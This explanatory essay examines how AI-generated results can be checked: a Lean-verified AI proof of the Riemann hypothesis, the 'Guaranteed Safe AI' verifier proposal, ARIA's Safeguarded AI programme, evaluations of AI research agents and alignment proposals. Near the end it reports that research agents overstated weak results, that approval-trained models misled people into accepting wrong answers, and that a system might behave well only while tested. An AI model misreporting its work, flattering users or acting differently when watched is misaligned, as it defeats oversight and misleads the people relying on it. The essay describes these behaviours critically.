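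The certificate is enough for some purposes. Mathematicians have written hundreds of papers and books about what follows if the hypothesis is true, and they can now use those results without waiting for anyone to explain the proof. But few of them had doubted the hypothesis, so they expected to learn more from the argument than from confirmation that the hypothesis was true. In March, Tao said that people valued such problems partly because they believed a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Understanding AI reports that the proof is so long, broad and rough that nobody can yet say whether it contains either.

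Someone who understands a proof can see which assumptions it needs and where else the method might work. To extend the Riemann proof beyond Dirichlet L-functions, for example, mathematicians would have to know which steps depend on special properties of those functions. Lean confirms that each step is valid, but it doesn't identify the ones that depend on those properties.

A second claimed proof appeared on the same day, in a draft of about 900 pages that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI assistance. Mathematicians can read it and are still working through it. Masullo says it is incomplete, and *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports gaps in its logic. The first proof is certain but obscure, so mathematicians don't yet have one they can both read and rely on.

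According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026), James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medalist, was "super excited" about Alpöge's proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. He also noted that no human fully understood it yet. He had been more critical of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September, when he told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

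Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of formal proof, doesn't think anyone has to understand a whole proof. He told Live Science that in a paper with 20 authors, each may understand only their own part, "and that's fine". But in his example somebody understands every part and can answer a reader's questions about it, whereas an AI-written proof may have parts that no person has ever understood. Buzzard also doesn't seem to think that a certificate is enough, since he told the Royal Society meeting in October that the AI labs were doing only one part of the job.

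People who accept a certificate before understanding the proof can reply that understanding comes more easily afterwards. Mathematicians once had to study a long proof for months to find out whether it was worth studying. Those who now work through the Riemann proof can be fairly sure that they aren't wasting their time. Even Woit agrees, in a reply to a reader of *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, that an AI-written paper with a Lean-verified proof of something new and important must contain something worthwhile, so it may be worth digging for.

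Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has already published a draft that explains the methods in the Riemann proof, according to unwire.hk. Early readers say a central idea is to carry over methods from the Weil conjectures, which include a version of the hypothesis for finite number systems that was proved in the 1970s. Datta reports that one team reduced the 17 million lines of Lean to about 76,000, less than half a percent of the original. At 50 lines a page, that would still be about 1,500 pages.

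AI systems can also help make long or obscure solutions readable. Woit notes that within hours of the Yang–Mills Lean code's release, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into readable documents. Such a document may not match the code, but a mistake in it would do less harm than usual because the theorem wouldn't depend on it.

But finding an explanation may take a very long time. Mathematicians proved the four color theorem in 1976 by having a computer check a large number of cases. They later found a simpler proof, but it also needs a computer, and after 50 years nobody has found one that a person could check by hand. Many AI-generated proofs may be easier to simplify. Still, if AI systems keep producing certified results faster than people can explain them, most of those results will have to wait for an explanation.

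Tao objects that people may lose something even if the explanations do arrive. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, he compared open problems to lighthouses, which help mathematicians find their way but aren't their destination. He argued that failed attempts and partial results can teach mathematicians more than the final solution, and that they may never explore those routes if a machine solves the problem first. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" now harms mathematics.

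This is a reason to care about how mathematicians work, and it would apply even if every proof came with a clear explanation. It matters less to a customer who needs a correct program or an engineer who needs a theorem to hold, since neither would explore the alternatives. Both could do without an explanation if they were certain that the formal statement matched what they meant.

The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award Alpöge its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the proof "an announcement of historic significance" and expects it to take time to understand, according to International Business Times. As of December 2026, no journal had published a complete account that people could read. Under the prize rules, mathematicians must generally accept a proof, but Bridson says the rules date from "a pre-AI era", when mathematicians normally accepted a proof because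 some of them had understood it.

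## Whether claims about the physical world can be checked in the same way

Mathematicians could be sure of the Riemann hypothesis without understanding a proof of it, because the hypothesis is about objects with exact definitions. Drugs, power grids and robots have no such definitions, so anyone who wants to prove something about them must first describe them mathematically. The proof is then about that description, or *model*.

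Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 2 meters per second, and its brakes reduce its speed by 2 meters per second every second. Its stopping distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{2^2}{2 \times 2} = 1 \text{ meter},$$

so one can prove that it won't hit a person standing more than a meter away when it starts to brake. On a wet floor, the brakes might work only half as well. The stopping distance would then be 2 meters, and the robot could hit someone 1.5 meters away. The proof would still be valid, but only for a dry floor.

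The model has therefore become part of the specification. Its author can make the assumption explicit by proving that the robot stops within a meter if its brakes work at least as well as the model assumes. Someone still has to measure the brakes in the warehouse to check that they do.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) describes how engineers used a tool called PropCheck before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021 to prove that bugs in the lander's software wouldn't make it fail. The proof did not cover the landing itself, and a defective transistor could still have stopped the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. If proofs removed all of the software risk, the chance of failure would fall from 50% to about 40%.

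### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending formal guarantees to AI systems that act in the world. They argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for dangerous systems. For instance, a self-driving car may cover a million miles safely, but the result may no longer apply if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. Their proposal has three parts:

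- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* provides evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The AI system itself can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier has to approve what it does. For a self-driving car, the specification would be a ranked set of driving rules, and the world model would cover the car, the road, the weather and other road users. Monitors would check during the drive whether the model's assumptions still held. If they didn't, a backup system would take over, because switching off a moving car's controller would be dangerous.

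Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The three scales are separate, so a level 3 world model does not correspond to a level 3 verifier.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
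| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models made by people | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI system | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Property-based tests with randomized conditions |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logical rules in which neural networks define some concepts | Fuzzing based on inputs and outputs |
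| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | Fuzzing that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want in every situation | The same search, directed by internal states |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
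| 9 | | | A reliable upper limit on the chance of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. A machine-checked proof is at level 9 even if it is too long to read. Dalrymple and colleagues consider that sufficient, since people need to understand only the small program that checks the proof. But if the proof relied on a level 1 world model, it would be a rigorous result about a simulator that nobody understands.

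Errors in the model also add up. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan of n steps that is provably safe in the model will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With a 0.1% chance of error per step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is only about 37%. To keep it above 99%, the chance of error would have to be about one in 100,000 per step. One option is to approve a system for a short period, after which it goes into a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

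### Whether anyone could build the model

The most ambitious examples in the proposal involve biology. In one, an AI system would check DNA sequences before a machine made them and prove that the risk of harmful use was below a set limit. Dickson objects that predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

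A perfect simulation would also need accurate data about the body's starting state. In 2024, Google researchers finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for property-based testing, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving DNA safe would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He thinks a world model only replaces one problem with another, because somebody then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

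A commenter on Dickson's essay calls the DNA argument a straw man because Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a much narrower version, a machine that provably can't make specific pathogens. Both versions are in their paper. The narrow one seems feasible, since a program can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, but it wouldn't stop a dangerous virus that nobody had thought to list.

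Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that a model needn't be complete or certain. It can include a range of possibilities, and the verifier can check all of them. The warehouse robot's model, for example, could allow for a person walking in any direction at any normal speed. Nobody would have to predict what the person would do, but the robot would slow down more often than necessary.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can't be very dangerous unless it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such plans are possible, accurate enough models of the world must be possible too. This is a good reason to think that the models could exist, but not that people could read or audit them. They also doubt that a model of human behavior could be both accurate and understandable.

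One argument for using a world model is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because other people can then challenge them. But guaranteeing safety requires a more accurate model than estimating a failure rate does.

AI progress may help with some parts more than others. Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI was likely to help with proving theorems, and the formal proofs of 2026 have confirmed this. He saw much less evidence that it would help with modeling. A system can practise proofs millions of times against a proof checker, but building a biological model requires measurements from living things.

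### Defining harm and identifying the machine

Even with a perfect model, somebody would have to define what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on what people do with it, and they may disagree about whether the result was harmful. A simpler measure could stand in for harm, but a capable system might find actions that score well on it but still hurt people. Dickson makes a similar point about misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

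Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this is difficult and suggest starting with narrower requirements. Engineers can often specify the behavior of a whole system even if they can't specify its parts. For example, nobody has a formal definition of a pedestrian that a car's camera could use, but "the car doesn't hit anything" is a condition on positions and speeds. AI systems could also suggest specifications and look for cases where two versions conflict. Dalrymple and colleagues add, correctly, that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do, but this doesn't make the statement easier to write.

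A customer can check a proof about a machine's design and still not know whether the machine in front of them follows it, because the machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Dickson argues that finding out would take continuous physical inspections, and that a person using a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether a proof applies to the system that is answering. A proof also can't show that a sensor's readings are right.

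Dalrymple and colleagues propose starting with simple hardware, such as sensors and memory chips that reveal tampering or erase their secret keys if someone interferes with them. Larger machines would then use only verified parts. This might work for new equipment in a power station, but it wouldn't help with most existing machines, and somebody would still have to inspect the factory.

### What Safeguarded AI has produced

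The largest test of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million research program at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple initially led the program, which began in mid-2024 and originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine British teams were to work on ways to provide these guarantees.

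In November 2025, ARIA canceled the part of the plan that would have trained specialized AI models. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of projects on physical systems and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. The program's website, *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding.

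The clearest result from a physical application is preparatory work by one team, which interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and is now developing tools with industrial partners. As of December 2026, ARIA's website didn't report any physical system operating under the kind of guarantee Dalrymple and colleagues proposed.

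This doesn't prove the critics right, because ARIA canceled the planned demonstrations before they could test the approach, citing the speed of AI progress. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that an international agreement to let powerful AI act only through verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely. Still, ARIA's program has moved to software, where a world model is easiest to write because software follows exact rules much more closely than a human body does. In an earlier American program, verified software withstood sustained attacks by security experts on real machines, including a helicopter with a crew.

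Ammann hasn't given up on physical systems. One method under development is the *neural certificate*, which could show that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. The idea comes from *Lyapunov functions*, quantities that keep falling until a system reaches its normal state. Suppose that, in a model of the grid, the controller halves any deviation x from the normal frequency every second. The quantity V(x) = x² then falls to a quarter of its value, since

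$$V\!\left(\frac{x}{2}\right) = \frac{x^2}{4} < V(x) \quad \text{whenever } x \ne 0.$$

This one inequality shows that the frequency returns to normal from any starting point, so nobody has to simulate every possible disturbance. For a real grid, an AI system would search for a suitable function, and a small trusted program would check that its value always falls. That check would cover only the model of the grid, so engineers would still have to find out whether the grid itself behaved the same way.

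Ammann also lists as an open problem how an outsider could know that a proof is about the system in question, which is essentially Dickson's objection.

### Research that nobody can check by proof

Most scientific claims don't come with a formal model, so people check them by experiment or ask experts to judge the evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used expert judgment in what they call *shadow evaluations*. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

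The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas similar to the researchers' own, dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets, and presented these weak negative results as real findings. A computer could have confirmed that the code ran, but it took someone who knew the subject to see that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

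AI reviewers noticed many of the same problems. The agents asked for reviews dozens of times while they worked, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of redesigning the experiments. They also stopped after spending less than half of their budget for the model. AI criticism was therefore useful for judging the work, but it didn't lead the agents to improve it enough.

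The study covered only two papers, and the authors knew they were reviewing AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. However, their reviews weren't borderline, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results. Kirgis and colleagues chose this method partly because ordinary peer review is easy to exploit. A company can submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones reviewers accept.

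Claims in laboratory science are also harder to check because experiments take time, as a dispute in September 2026 showed. Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 AI agents had spent 21 hours searching genetic databases for *reverse transcriptases*, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. The pattern resembles one in the bacterial system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

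Other biologists can look for the pattern in the same data. Finding out what it does is much harder, and nobody had done so when the company announced the results. Shares in gene-editing companies had already fallen when the geneticist Aaron Engelhart, quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, called the results "very interesting" but said they didn't demonstrate gene editing.

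Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his team had been studying the same system for four years. He had used Claude for much of that work and shared key findings with it, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on those findings. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledged that the enzyme was already known and claimed to have discovered only the pattern beside it.

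If Mestre's team did find the same pattern, the pattern is more credible, though Anthropic's claim to have found it first is weaker. The match wouldn't show where Claude got the idea. Outsiders would need the training data and a full record of the agents' work to determine that, and Anthropic hadn't even published the exact prompts. Experiments on the enzyme couldn't determine it either, because the enzyme behaves the same way whoever discovered it.

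### Judging proposals for aligning AI

Proposals for making advanced AI systems do what people intend may be the hardest kind of solution to check. A proposal has to work in situations nobody has tried, possibly with systems more capable than the people judging it. Researchers have no agreed formal definition of success, and a failed experiment with a very powerful system might be impossible to undo.

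Some researchers nevertheless think people can recognize a good proposal more easily than they can invent one. They point to cryptography, where recognizing a good encryption system is easier than designing one, and understanding an attack is easier than discovering it. People can also follow a convincing argument that a formal definition leaves something out, even if they wouldn't have noticed the gap themselves. If the same is true of alignment, AI systems could produce many proposals and criticisms, and people could choose among them.

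The opposing view is that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, so the main danger is that they will accept a bad proposal, rather than overlook a good one. Philosophers have defended persuasive arguments for centuries without agreeing on which are right. Looking for more objections helps, but each objection may also be flawed, and it's not clear when anyone could safely stop looking and turn the system on.

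Cryptography can support this view too. Designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, may have taken only a tenth as much work as learning what makes such a system good, including what kinds of attack it has to resist. Nobody has yet proved AES secure. If cryptographers could reliably recognize a secure system, designing one might be relatively easy.

The optimists answer that many failures in cryptography came from fairly obvious gaps, which people would have investigated if expert work had been cheap, as AI might make it. That is plausible for gaps that experts can already see, but less reassuring when nobody knows what to look for. The skeptics' comparison with cryptography may even understate the difficulty, since they expect alignment to be harder and more like philosophy.

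Formal guarantees would avoid part of this dispute. With a reliable verifier, people would only have to judge whether an AI system's actions met the specification, not what its motives were. But they would still need an informal argument that the formal definition of harm matched what they meant by harm, and that the world model left out nothing important. A flaw could be hidden in that argument as easily as in any other. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified software could replace general AI systems, because it would be less capable at many tasks and companies would keep using the alternatives.

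The best evidence so far is a reason for caution. When Wen and colleagues trained models to win people's approval, people accepted more of the models' wrong answers, even though the questions had known answers. Cryptographers can publish a new system and let people attack it for years before anyone relies on it, but alignment researchers lack that advantage. They can test a method on today's AI systems, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a system might recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts. Even if the tests are fair, only an informal argument supports the claim that the method will also work on much more capable systems.
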